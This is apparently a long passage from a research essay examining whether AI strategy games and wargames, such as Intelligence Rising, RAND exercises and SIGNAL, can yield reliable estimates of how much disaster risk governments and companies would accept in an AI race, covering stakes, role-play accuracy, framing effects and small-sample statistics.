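Under the standard theory, anyone who takes the certain sum in the first choice should take the 11% chance in the second, because the two choices differ only in an outcome with an 89% chance, which is the same for both options within each choice. But many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. Race models normally rely on the standard theory, since they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability.

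Gneezy and colleagues set X at either 100 Kenyan shillings (about 80 cents) or 10,000 shillings (about $80), so the top prize was worth up to four or five months' income. Some students chose for real money and others hypothetically. Departures from the theory became more common as the stakes rose. Hypothetical choices about large sums predicted real choices about large sums better than real choices about small sums did.

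This result is good news for strategy games, because it suggests that asking people to imagine a huge prize may be more useful than paying them £2. It partly conflicts with Holt and Laury's results, in which imagining a large prize had almost no effect. Perhaps a guaranteed gain is easier to imagine than a change in the odds, but neither experiment tested this. Other comparisons of paid and unpaid risk tasks have mostly found small differences at ordinary laboratory stakes, so adding a modest prize to a strategy game would probably not change players' choices much.

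High stakes could also affect how well people reason. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one problem, they had to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test, and most people ignore how rare the disease is. The students worked for no bonus, a bonus of up to $1.30, or a bonus of up to $130, which was more than a typical student's monthly income.

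With the largest bonus, students spent about 40% longer on each problem but did hardly any better. Between 40% and 90% of their answers were still wrong, depending on the task. They improved significantly in only one of the six tasks, a test of trick questions like the one Sheremeta used. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results, and these forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

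So unpaid players may not reason much worse than people with a lot at stake. If a team misjudges the probability of disaster in a game, a real cabinet might make the same mistake. This is a reason to keep choice noise in a model of governments instead of assuming that high stakes would make them think clearly. The evidence doesn't help us estimate D/V, because the problems had right answers, and there is no right answer to how much a government should want to win.

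### Reputation and immersion

Organisers of strategy games can reply that money isn't people's only motive. A former official doesn't want to look foolish in front of her colleagues, and after a few hours of argument the crisis may feel real enough for her to take it seriously.

The evidence for immersion in AI strategy games comes mostly from the people who run them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were often more engaged in person than online, where email distracted them. They also saw some players change their beliefs about AI considerably, and they think playing often conveys the speed of change better than abstract discussion does. They stress that these are facilitators' impressions. A separate study is using surveys and interviews to measure the game's effects on players more carefully.

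These observations make it plausible that players try hard, but absorbed players may want to win even more, which would make the estimate worse. To show that immersion makes up for the difference between the game's stakes and real ones, researchers would need evidence that absorbed players weigh disaster more heavily, not just that they pay attention.

Reputation can change behavior in competitive games. In one contest experiment that Sheremeta reviews, participants bid less when they saw each other's photographs. The researchers argued that the photographs reduced social distance and made participants more cooperative. If players in a strategy game respond the same way, sitting around a table together could offset some of the pleasure of winning.

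How a player can gain respect probably depends on the audience. All the conference sessions of Intelligence Rising took place at effective altruism events, where many people worry about AI risk and a player might gain respect by arguing for caution. Among defence officials, she might gain more by standing up to China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in almost every game at least one actor championed safety, and suggest that this might reflect players' own biases or a cynical attempt to gain influence within the game.

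Organisers could test fairly easily whether concern for reputation affects players' decisions to deploy. In half of the sessions, chosen at random, each player would announce her decision to the room. In the other half, she would write it down, and the facilitator would promise never to reveal it. If players are equally willing to deploy in both, reputation matters little for that decision. Otherwise, organisers will know whether that particular audience makes players more or less willing to deploy.

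### From money to national survival

Smith argued that laboratory findings should also hold outside the laboratory, as long as conditions are similar. He suggested responding to the criticism that an experiment is unrealistic by asking whether the unrealistic feature is a parameter of the theory. If it isn't, the criticism applies as much to the theory as to the experiment. In a race model, the stakes, V and D, are parameters that the modeler wants to estimate, so it is fair to object that the experiment used the wrong values.

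The largest real prizes in the experiments above were a few hundred dollars. Even within that range, Holt and Laury found that multiplying the stakes by 20 changed how cautious people were, so a value of risk aversion that fits choices about $4 doesn't fit choices about $77. The survival of a country can't sensibly be expressed as a multiple of $77. Participants also risked only leaving with less money than they had hoped for, which is a loss they could recover from.

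Participants in these experiments also decide for themselves and bear the consequences, while a president or a chief executive decides mostly for other people. A chief executive whose company wins the race might become one of the richest people in history, but if its AI causes a catastrophe, she bears only a tiny part of the harm. In this respect, a game in which players lose little from a disaster may be more realistic than it looks.

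Experiments with money are therefore a better guide to the direction of errors than to their size. If unpaid players accept a 25% risk of disaster to double their chance of winning, Holt and Laury's results suggest that people with real stakes would accept less. A simulated disaster also does players little harm, and they enjoy winning, so they probably take more risk than real decision-makers would. A modeler could treat 25% as closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. But these results come from gambles in which people could only gain money. A government convinced it will lose the race may see all its options as losses, and might then take risks it would never take if it were ahead.

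## Whether players choose as the people they portray would

Even a player with as much at stake as a president would not be the president. She has her own views about AI, and may know little about how presidents think. If she decides in role to deploy a risky system, her choice may express any of these:

- **Her own preferences.** She would take the risk herself.
- **Her theory of the role.** She thinks a president would take it.
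- **The pressure of the situation.** A rival is about to win and her teammates are urging her on, so she takes a risk that she would neither have wanted nor predicted.

A player's own preferences are of no use to someone modelling governments. Her beliefs about how the person she portrays would choose are useful if they're correct, but a questionnaire could collect them more cheaply than a game. The best reason to run a game is that players may respond to pressure much as real decision-makers would, even if they couldn't have predicted their responses.

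*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried to predict how its new competitors would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They acted so differently in these roles from how they expected the companies to behave that they ignored the result. A Contact manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

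### When role-players predicted real decisions

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested role-play on real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. The material for each conflict was a short description, a description of every role, and a list of decisions the parties might have made. Each role-player read one role and stayed in it. The players acted out the conflict in groups until they reached a decision or ran out of time, then marked the result on the list. Game theorists received the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Other participants, mostly students, did the same using unaided judgement.

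One of the conflicts took place in 1975, after Syria dammed the Euphrates. Filling the reservoir reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. Students played the dispute under invented country names. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria could release more water. In nine of the ten groups, the dispute ended with Syria releasing more water, as the real one did.

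In the 2002 study, which covered six conflicts, 64% of role-play forecasts matched the real decision, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have scored 27%. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one of the six and added three new ones:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
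|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
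| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The most common decision among the role-playing groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, more than people had expected. Green and a colleague had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, and the median guesses were 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

This result is the most encouraging in the literature for anyone hoping to learn about governments from strategy games. Most of the role-players were students with no personal stake in steel plants or the Euphrates, so their own preferences probably don't explain it. The nurses' dispute is a partial exception. In most of those groups, Green cast people as union or management according to which side they said they would identify with, so their own sympathies may have contributed to the result.

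### Objections and replies

Several researchers commented on the 2002 study in the journal that published it. Paul Goodwin, and separately Ido Erev and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might do better with some types of conflict than with others. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion, and he invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research.

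He then tested the suggestion himself, choosing the three new cases to match the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as disputes over a shared resource. The game theorists scored 39% on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the earlier ones, but role-players scored 63% on the same three.

J. Scott Armstrong (2002), who is not the Armstrong of the race model, answered other objections from reviewers in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. One was that Green expected role-play to do best and might have influenced participants unintentionally. Armstrong replied that people in experiments care more about looking good than about pleasing the researcher. A better answer may be that the players didn't know what had really happened, so they could hardly have aimed for it. Another objection was the lack of financial rewards. In response, Armstrong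 cited a review of ten studies that found little evidence that payment makes forecasts more accurate.

Armstrong was not a neutral referee. The role-play results for four of the six original conflicts came from his earlier work. He also reports that, with the editor's permission, he told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers.

Green points out two limitations that matter more here. First, he has no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so he may have compared role-play with experts' hunches. His results don't show that a race model would forecast badly. Second, he compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, when he could have known what was decided. Someone forecasting the AI race would have to write the list before knowing the outcome.

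### Imagining a role and acting it out

People predicted decisions less accurately when they imagined themselves in the roles than when they acted them out, in the nine conflicts that Green and Armstrong (2011) used in *Role Thinking*. They asked 103 students and 27 naval postgraduates to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision, which is a simpler method than role-playing. The students were right 33% of the time and the naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% expected by chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

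So interaction seems to explain the difference. But the two groups also had different tasks, because the people who imagined the roles were predicting someone else's decision, while the role-players were making one. Nobody in the study made the decision alone and in role, as a person would when answering a survey question such as "You are the President. Do you deploy?"

The conflict that Green dropped in 2005 helps to show what kind of interaction matters. The players were the board of a drug company in dispute with consumers of one of its drugs, Panalba, and nobody played the consumers. The board members could talk only to each other, but 76% of groups made the real board's decision, compared with 34% of people using unaided judgement. Game theorists did even better, at 84%, which Green suggests was because the board acted out of simple self-interest. Arguing with colleagues in role may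 be enough, without a live opponent. This is encouraging for RAND's exercises, in which a single committee advises the President.

Roles can also change what people believe. Green cites an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) in which participants read identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Estimates differed between participants who knew beforehand that they would represent the complainant and those who knew they would represent the defendant.

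A player in the role of a chief executive may come to believe that her company's AI is safe. If real chief executives do the same, the game is realistic in this respect. But an analyst who assumes she believes the risk stated in the rules would mistake her optimism for a willingness to risk disaster. The facilitator should therefore wait until players have settled into their roles before asking them to estimate the risk.

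### A correct prediction does not give a number

Even if Green's results carried over to AI strategy games and players always picked the option that the real government would pick, a modeler could still get the government's preferences badly wrong.

In the invented race, a government that considers disaster twice as bad as winning is good (a D/V of 2) plays Unsafe when the risk of disaster is below about 12%. Players with a D/V of 0.42 play Unsafe when the risk is below about 29%. At a risk of 10%, both play Unsafe, so the game correctly predicts the government's choice. At a risk of 20%, a modeler who uses 0.42 for the government will predict Unsafe, but the government will play Safe.

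Short lists of options also leave out amounts. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option on his lists would have been as a forecast, and for three of the eight conflicts most of them gave no option full marks. In the Euphrates dispute, one rater objected that the "correct" option implied that Syria would release enough water to meet Iraq's needs, which the real decision did not specify. A race model needs a measure of how much safety an actor gives up, which is more like the amount of water released than the decision to release some.

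The share of groups that choose an option looks more like a number a modeler could use, but a single real outcome can't confirm it. Scott Armstrong describes a negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Role-play gave a 42% chance that the talks would end with the contract cancelled, while unaided judgement gave 12%. The contract was cancelled, which favours role-play but would have favoured a forecast of 90% even more.

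The accuracy scores have the same weakness. If the real parties faced a decision repeatedly and would have chosen one of two options 70% of the time and the other 30%, a perfect simulation would match the one real outcome 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²). A score of about 60% could therefore come from an excellent simulation of an unpredictable conflict or a mediocre simulation of a predictable one.

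To check a parameter, researchers would need real decisions made at several levels of risk, to see whether players and real actors change their choice at the same level. Green's conflicts don't provide this because each happened only once.

### What the name of a game can change

If players respond strongly to their situation, they may also respond to how the organisers describe it. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told some players it was called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game". The name affected cooperation far more than people predicting the players' behavior had expected. Predictions based on the players' reputations failed to distinguish those who cooperated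 from those who defected.

Students in the "Community Game" were twice as likely to cooperate, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on naïve realism at Knowledge (XXG). Suppose that a name had an effect of this size in the invented race, so that 67% of teams played Unsafe under one name and 33% under another. With a stated risk of 20% and k (how closely choices follow payoffs) set to 10, the logit rule gives:

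| Share playing Unsafe | Estimated D/V | Highest risk the team would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.55 | 26% |
| 33% | 1.25 | 16% |

The estimate more than doubles, although the rules, payoffs and players are the same.

However, the name may change what players expect of each other without changing their preferences. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2020) used the same two names in a game where players contribute to a common pot. Contributions were higher in the "Wall Street" version, the opposite of what one might expect. The difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for players' beliefs, including what they thought others expected of them.

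In the invented race, players with a D/V of 0.85 would choose Unsafe 43% of the time if they were sure their rival would play Safe, and 57% if they were sure it would play Unsafe. An analyst who assumed both groups saw a two-thirds chance of Unsafe would estimate a D/V of 1.05 from the first group and 0.75 from the second. An analyst who had asked the players what they expected would get 0.85 both times. So asking could remove some of the effect of the name, but not all of it if names also change what players want. *Accounting for Preferences and Beliefs in Social Framing Effects* (2023) measured both preferences and beliefs and found that each predicted cooperation, but that framing had mixed effects.

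Organisers can't avoid the problem by leaving a game unnamed, because players still associate it with situations they know. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) asked Americans how much of 100 units they would put into a common pot. People who read that it was the "Teamwork Game" offered 57 on average, and those who read that it was the "Paying Taxes Game" offered 41. Among people who saw no name, those who said the game reminded them of teamwork offered 56 on average, and the others offered 45. These choices were hypothetical, as choices in strategy games usually are.

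The same word can also have opposite effects in different places. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which calling the game a "community experiment" raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany, probably because the German word for community has worse associations there. If organisers run an AI game in several countries, its wording may affect players' choices differently in each.

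### Calling it a race

No experiment seems to compare the same AI game with and without the word "race". Fernández Domingos and Han told their players they were in a "technological race", but ran no version with a different description.

The nearest evidence is *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014). Cone and Rand gave 751 people 40 cents each and asked how much they would contribute to a pot that would be doubled and divided among four players. Some read about a "common project" with their group, while others read that they would "compete with 3 other opponents". The researchers also asked half to decide within ten seconds and the other half to wait at least that long.

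Cone and Rand report that people contributed more when they had to hurry in the competitive version, but that the time limit made no significant difference in the cooperative version. Hurried players were more cooperative under the competitive wording than under the cooperative wording. The earlier experiment they were repeating had found less cooperation overall under competitive wording, but its instructions differed more between versions and announced that there would be a winner. The word "race" may well make players more reckless, but these results are too inconsistent to say by how much. Teams in strategy games also have minutes to decide, whereas the hurried players in these experiments had seconds.

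The names of the options may matter as well as the name of the game. An option called "Safe" sounds responsible, which could push players towards it. According to *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a review of how wording affects economic games, Capraro and Rand (2018) had people choose between an equal division of money and one with a larger total. Participants tended to choose whichever option the researchers had described as the nice thing to do. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) found an effect in the same direction. But in *Cooperation in the Gig Economy* (2023), a study of freelancers on Upwork, 86% cooperated with moral labels and 85% without, though labels had little room to raise a rate that was already so high.

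Organisers of a strategy game should try to use the language that the real actors use, even if it isn't neutral. Real politicians and executives talk about an AI "race", and if that word makes them more reckless, a game without it would underestimate how much risk they accept. An estimate from a game that uses their language would apply only while they keep using it, so a modeler who wants to know what would happen if governments began to treat AI as a joint project shouldn't assume that D/V would stay the same.

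### Who plays

Players' backgrounds can affect their choices as much as the wording does. In *Cooperation in the Gig Economy*, freelancers cooperated at a rate of 85%, compared with about 50% in earlier one-shot experiments. *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports an experiment by Marwell and Ames in which economics students contributed 20% of their money to a common pot, while other participants contributed 49%. People played as themselves in both cases, though, and giving players a role might reduce such differences if they set their own habits aside.

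There is little evidence on whether experienced people play roles differently. For the nurses' dispute, Green recruited two groups of union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but when he asked what would have happened next, both chose the real decision. Sixteen of the 20 student groups had matched it. In the steel plant case, Green gave eight groups "natural leaders" as chairmen and people with quantitative skills as finance directors or planners. Five of these groups matched the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups whose roles were assigned at random.

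These results suggest that students can stand in for professionals when the task is to pick a decision from a list. They provide little evidence about heads of government, who reach office through a long process that may select for ambition or tolerance of risk. Such a difference might not change which of three options a group picks, but it could change the level of risk at which the group switches from one option to another.

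Players came to Intelligence Rising mostly by word of mouth, so they were far from a random sample. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them as clustered around groups interested in AI strategy and AI risk. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Only four games were for AI companies. Of the games with a location, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States and none in China.

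Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the players' expertise makes the game more realistic. It probably gives them a better theory of how AI companies work, but they also bring their own opinions about AI risk. No team accepted the offer to delay deployment for safety reasons, although one would expect people who worry about AI risk to be unusually cautious. The players' own preferences therefore can't easily explain these decisions. The game may have put real pressure on them, apart from its victory conditions.

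The players may also have been acting out a belief that AI companies are reckless. A modeler would then be measuring the AI safety community's opinion of companies while thinking she was measuring the companies' risk tolerance. If she used the model to argue that companies need regulation, the argument would be circular.

Some roles are hard to play even for people who know them well. When an election in the game changed the party in power, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that "even U.S. citizens are not adept" at quickly switching from one party's president to the other's. Players who can't make the switch will portray the two presidents as more alike than they are, so a modeler would underestimate how much an election changes American preferences. If Americans have trouble portraying their own presidents, a mostly British group is unlikely to do better with the Chinese leadership. The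 facilitators noticed that players became more confident in their roles over the years, but this doesn't show that their portrayals became more accurate.

### Separating the player from the role

Organisers could measure some of these biases by changing one thing at a time. To test the wording, they could call the exercise an "AI race" in a random half of the sessions and an "AI transition" in the rest. If the estimates of D/V differ, a modeler should report both.

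Researchers could also ask every player two questions before the game: how large a risk of disaster she would accept to double her chance of winning, and how large a risk she thinks the person she will portray would accept. Suppose a player answers 5% for herself and 15% for the chief executive she will play, then deploys in the game at a 25% risk of disaster. The game situation probably explains the last ten percentage points, since neither her own preferences nor her view of the role does. The questions might influence players' choices, so some sessions should leave them out.

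Another test would be to have both Democrats and Republicans play presidents of both parties, again at random. Imagine that they choose Unsafe this often:

| | As a Democratic president | As a Republican president |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic players | 40% | 50% |
| Republican players | 60% | 70% |

Here, changing the president's party raises Unsafe play by 10 percentage points, and changing the player's party raises it by 20. Choices would then depend more on who is playing than on which president they portray. If the role accounted for nearly all the variation, who signed up to play would matter much less.

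Organisers could also compare groups, for example by running the same scenario with AI safety researchers, defence officials and business executives. Differences between the groups would show how far the estimates depend on who is recruited, but agreement wouldn't prove the estimates right, because all three groups might share the same mistaken idea of how China's leaders weigh the risk of catastrophe. Players from China would be a better check for this mistake than another group of Western experts, though few of them will have seen first-hand how the Politburo makes decisions.

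## How much a small number of sessions can show

Testing the effects of the wording, the roles and the choice of players requires splitting the sessions into smaller groups, and organisers of strategy games seldom have many sessions to split. If the leading team ends up racing rather than holding back in 60% of a small number of sessions, the long-run rate with similar players might be quite different from 60%.

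Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of the studies that use it. For a share p observed in n independent sessions, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The last two rows below use an exact method because the approximation is poor for very small samples.

| Sessions | Sessions with racing | 95% interval for the true rate |
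|---|---|---|
| 43 | 60% | 45% to 75% |
| 17 | 60% | 37% to 83% |
| 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |

The outcomes in this example are invented, but the 43 sessions match the number of Intelligence Rising games, 17 of which have surviving facilitators' forms. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. Given the invented outcomes, even 43 sessions wouldn't let an analyst be confident that teams race more often than not. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many sessions.

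This uncertainty carries over to estimates of the preferences that a race model needs. In the invented race from earlier, the logit rule converted the share of teams choosing Unsafe into an estimate of D/V, the harm of disaster relative to the value of winning. The estimate was 0.48 when 7 of 10 teams chose Unsafe at a 20% risk and k, which measures how closely choices follow payoffs, was 10.

If the true share is 35%, D/V is 1.21. If it is 93%, D/V is about −0.4, which would mean that teams prefer a disaster to losing. Ruling out negative values leaves a range from 0 to 1.21. The highest risk that teams would accept to double their chance of winning is then between 17% and 50%.

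This range assumes that the analyst knows k and that the players believed the stated risk. Even then, estimating D/V to within 0.1 would take about 460 independent teams.

### Why ten players are not ten observations

Counting players instead of sessions would overstate the sample size, because players in the same session tend to make similar choices. They hear the same briefing, face the same rival and argue with each other for hours.

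The within-session correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if players in the same session are no more alike than players in different sessions, and 1 if everyone in a session always chooses the same way. For sessions of m players, the *design effect* is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the number of independent players who would provide as much information.

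With ten players in a session and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the ten count as 2.7 independent players. A session of a hundred would count as only 3.3. Two sessions of ten would count as 5.4, so organisers who can recruit twenty people should split them into two sessions.

RAND's ten runs of Viral Uplift had 119 participants. If each had cast a vote and ρ was 0.3, the votes would have been worth about 28 independent ones. A 60% vote for some option would then have an interval of 42% to 78%, whereas an analyst who treated all 119 as independent would report 51% to 69%. (The 0.3 is an assumption. Organisers could estimate ρ by collecting private votes before and after the discussion, which would also show how much of the agreement comes from arguing.)

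Repeated decisions cause the same problem. Each decision in a race depends on the ones before it, so Pham and colleagues treat the whole race as their main independent unit.

Sessions may not be independent either. Three facilitators ran all the Intelligence Rising games, and each may have consistently ruled harshly or leniently on risky moves. If each ran a third of the games, and outcomes under the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.1, the 43 games would give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

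Facilitators can also bias the results in one direction, and running more games doesn't fix this. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that designers who also rule on a game's outcomes could push it towards the result a sponsor wants. They add that organisers often change a game between runs, so the runs can't be compared properly.

For example, if teams raced in 16 of 20 games under the old rules (80%) and 10 of 23 under the new ones (43%), the overall rate of 60% would not describe either version.

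### Partial pooling

An analyst with several small groups of sessions could estimate a separate rate for each group, but those estimates would be very imprecise. Estimating one rate for all the groups would ignore real differences between them. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small.

In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own rate is τ²/(τ² + p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of sessions in the group, p is the overall rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups.

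Only four of the Intelligence Rising games were for AI companies. If teams raced in three of those four, compared with 60% of games overall, and τ is 10 percentage points, the group's own rate would get a weight of 14%, and the estimate for AI companies would be 62% instead of 75%. With 20 such games and the same 75% racing rate, the weight would be 45% and the estimate 67%.

Moving each group's estimate towards the others usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, because extreme results in small groups are often due to luck. But the analyst has to know τ, and a few groups provide little information about it. If τ were 30 points, the estimate from the four games would be 69%. The method may also hide a real difference by moving an unusual group's estimate towards the others.

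Partial pooling can't correct an error that all the sessions share. If the victory conditions make every group more reckless, the overall average is too high, and partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards that average. The method also can't supply data on people who never played. An analyst who uses it to estimate a rate for China's leaders is assuming that they resemble the groups who played.

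### A simpler game, played hundreds of times

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, responded to the shortage of data by designing a game that they could run far more often. In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) argue that many conflicts are too complex to model from first principles and have too few historical examples to learn from. Both problems also apply to AI races. The researchers propose to fill this "complexity-scarcity gap" with "experimental wargames", which many groups play under controlled conditions.

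Their game, SIGNAL, is about nuclear escalation. Three players run the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange, and only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Players can trade, negotiate, threaten and attack, and fixed rules determine what happens, so no facilitator has to judge the results. The team collected data from 44 games of the board version between December 2018 and April 2019, and had recorded about 500 online games by the time the 2020 paper came out.

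Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that such data can be used to build, calibrate and test models. For example, board games that turned violent early tended to stay violent, which suggests that simulated countries in a model need a memory of past rounds. This finding helps with designing a model but doesn't estimate anyone's preferences. SIGNAL couldn't easily provide such an estimate, because its scoring rules assign players a preference for territory, growth and resources.

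Lakkaraju and colleagues also say that the goal is to detect how behavior changes when the experimenter changes a condition, not to predict behavior. The comparison within the game can then be valid even if players don't act as they would in the real world. This is a sound defence of the experiments, but it fits poorly with the claim about calibration, because calibrating a race model usually requires the level of a preference as well as the effect of a change.

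Even the size of a change may not carry over to the real world. In the invented race with k set to 10, compare a government with a D/V of 0.9 and players with a D/V of 0.4:

| | Chooses Unsafe at a 20% risk | Chooses Unsafe at a 10% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| Players | 73% | 88% | 15 points |

The game would correctly show that lowering the risk leads to more Unsafe play, but the change would be less than half as large as the government's.

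### What 425 games showed

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used 425 online games of SIGNAL to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones, make nuclear war more likely. Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons in 209 games and also had tailored ones in the other 216.

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both conditions. The difference was less than half a percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly −8 to +9 points. So even 425 games, which Reddie and Goldblum believe was the largest wargaming dataset at the time, could have been too few to detect an effect that would matter a great deal to a government.

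The published regressions also show how easy it is to overstate precision. With games as the unit of analysis, the estimated effect on the log-odds of nuclear use is 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218. With the 850 nuclear-armed players as the unit, the estimate is the same, but the standard error falls to 0.154 and the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, almost exactly doubles. Entering each game's result twice, once for each player, would produce the same changes, so the smaller standard error is probably wrong. The conclusion doesn't change, because the effect isn't significant either way.

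The large sample revealed a flaw in the design. Players knew that the game would last five rounds, so they could attack in the last one without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, the share of high-yield games with nuclear use fell from 73% to 61%. So in about one in eight of these games, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round. An organiser with four sessions could easily have missed this pattern.

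Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people using similar scenarios. Having tailored weapons raised the share who recommended nuclear use from about 33% to 64%, a statistically significant increase. Respondents with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to tick, and could tick as many as they liked, which may explain some of the increase. Having the weapons did not significantly affect the share who ranked a nuclear option first. Still, the choice between a survey and a game seems to have affected the result far more than sampling error did. Running either more often wouldn't show which is closer to what governments would do.

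### Precise answers about the wrong people

The SIGNAL team first described its approach in *Science* in 2018. Jenny Oberholtzer and colleagues objected in a 2019 reply in the same journal, *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, that a large number of unrepresentative players can produce results that are statistically significant but irrelevant to policy.

If 60% of 2,000 independent online players race, the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 62%. If 40% of real officials would race, that interval excludes the true figure for officials, and recruiting more online players would only narrow it around the wrong value. A sample of ten officials, four of whom race, would give an interval of 12% to 74%, which is too wide to be very informative but includes the true figure.

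Lakkaraju and colleagues answer that researchers should test whether experts and non-experts behave differently, rather than treat the possibility as a limitation of the method. Even if the two groups do differ, they say, the games can show the range of strategies people might use. They also note that people who play games are demographically diverse, though a diverse group of players can still be very different from the members of a cabinet.

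Reddie and Goldblum's data provide a weak test, since they recruited some of their players through a university laboratory and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Players who had worked in national security were about as likely as others to use nuclear weapons first, but the margin of error allows for a difference of about ten percentage points.

Language models can play thousands of sessions cheaply, but their choices can differ widely from people's. When Pham and colleagues had seven models play the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han, the models' average rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Some models may not be able to keep track of the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

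### The wargamer's trilemma

In *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023), members of the SIGNAL team acknowledge that their approach has costs. They describe a "trilemma" in which designers have to trade off three goals:

- **Analytical utility:** the game produces clean data that answer a specific question.
- **Contextual realism:** the game resembles the real situation.
- **Engagement:** players care enough about the game to think about their choices.

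Bored players may choose almost at random, which adds choice noise. But the free-form actions that make a game engaging also leave fewer observations of each action. If teams in 43 sessions choose between two options, each option gets about 21 choices on average, compared with about four if there are ten options. Reddie and colleagues note that games with more options need larger samples for this reason.

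Making a game less realistic doesn't always stop players from drawing on what they know about the real world. SIGNAL's designers used fictional countries to prevent this, but found that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Players of a simplified AI game with two unnamed "developers" might likewise think of particular companies.

Reddie and colleagues describe a compromise, the International Crisis War Game, in which teams with expertise in nuclear and cyber issues play a national security cabinet for three hours. Researchers script the opponent's moves and vary parts of the scenario between groups. RAND could adapt its Day After AGI exercises in this way by randomly varying one detail, such as the stated risk of losing control of the AI, and keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. The organisers would still have to recruit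 busy experts for every session, so the sample would probably stay small.

### The case against using games for numbers

Many practitioners think it is misguided to seek quantitative estimates from wargames. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College argue that expecting quantitative rigour from a wargame is "a basic misunderstanding" of the method, like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They think a game's value lies in what players say to each other when a plan fails.

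They mainly criticize the use of AI and computer models to decide what happens in a game. When a human expert rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, players can ask why and argue. They are more likely to accept a computer's ruling without question, even if it depends on guesses about weapons that nobody has used in war. Policymakers could accept an estimate from a strategy game in the same way. If they hear that players "often" cut safety, they will probably ask what that means, but if they see a D/V of 0.48 in a model, they may never learn that it came from ten teams.

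A small number of sessions is much better for finding strategies that players might try than for measuring how common those strategies are. A strategy that one group in ten would try has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 43 independent sessions, and an 83% chance in 17. A modeler who learns that some teams secretly break treaties, or ask governments to pay for safety work, can add those options to the model without knowing how often teams choose them.

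Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that the Naval War College's games before the Second World War had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze tactics. That would be an impressive record of identifying possibilities, but it is one commander's recollection, and he didn't say how many other scenarios in the games never happened.

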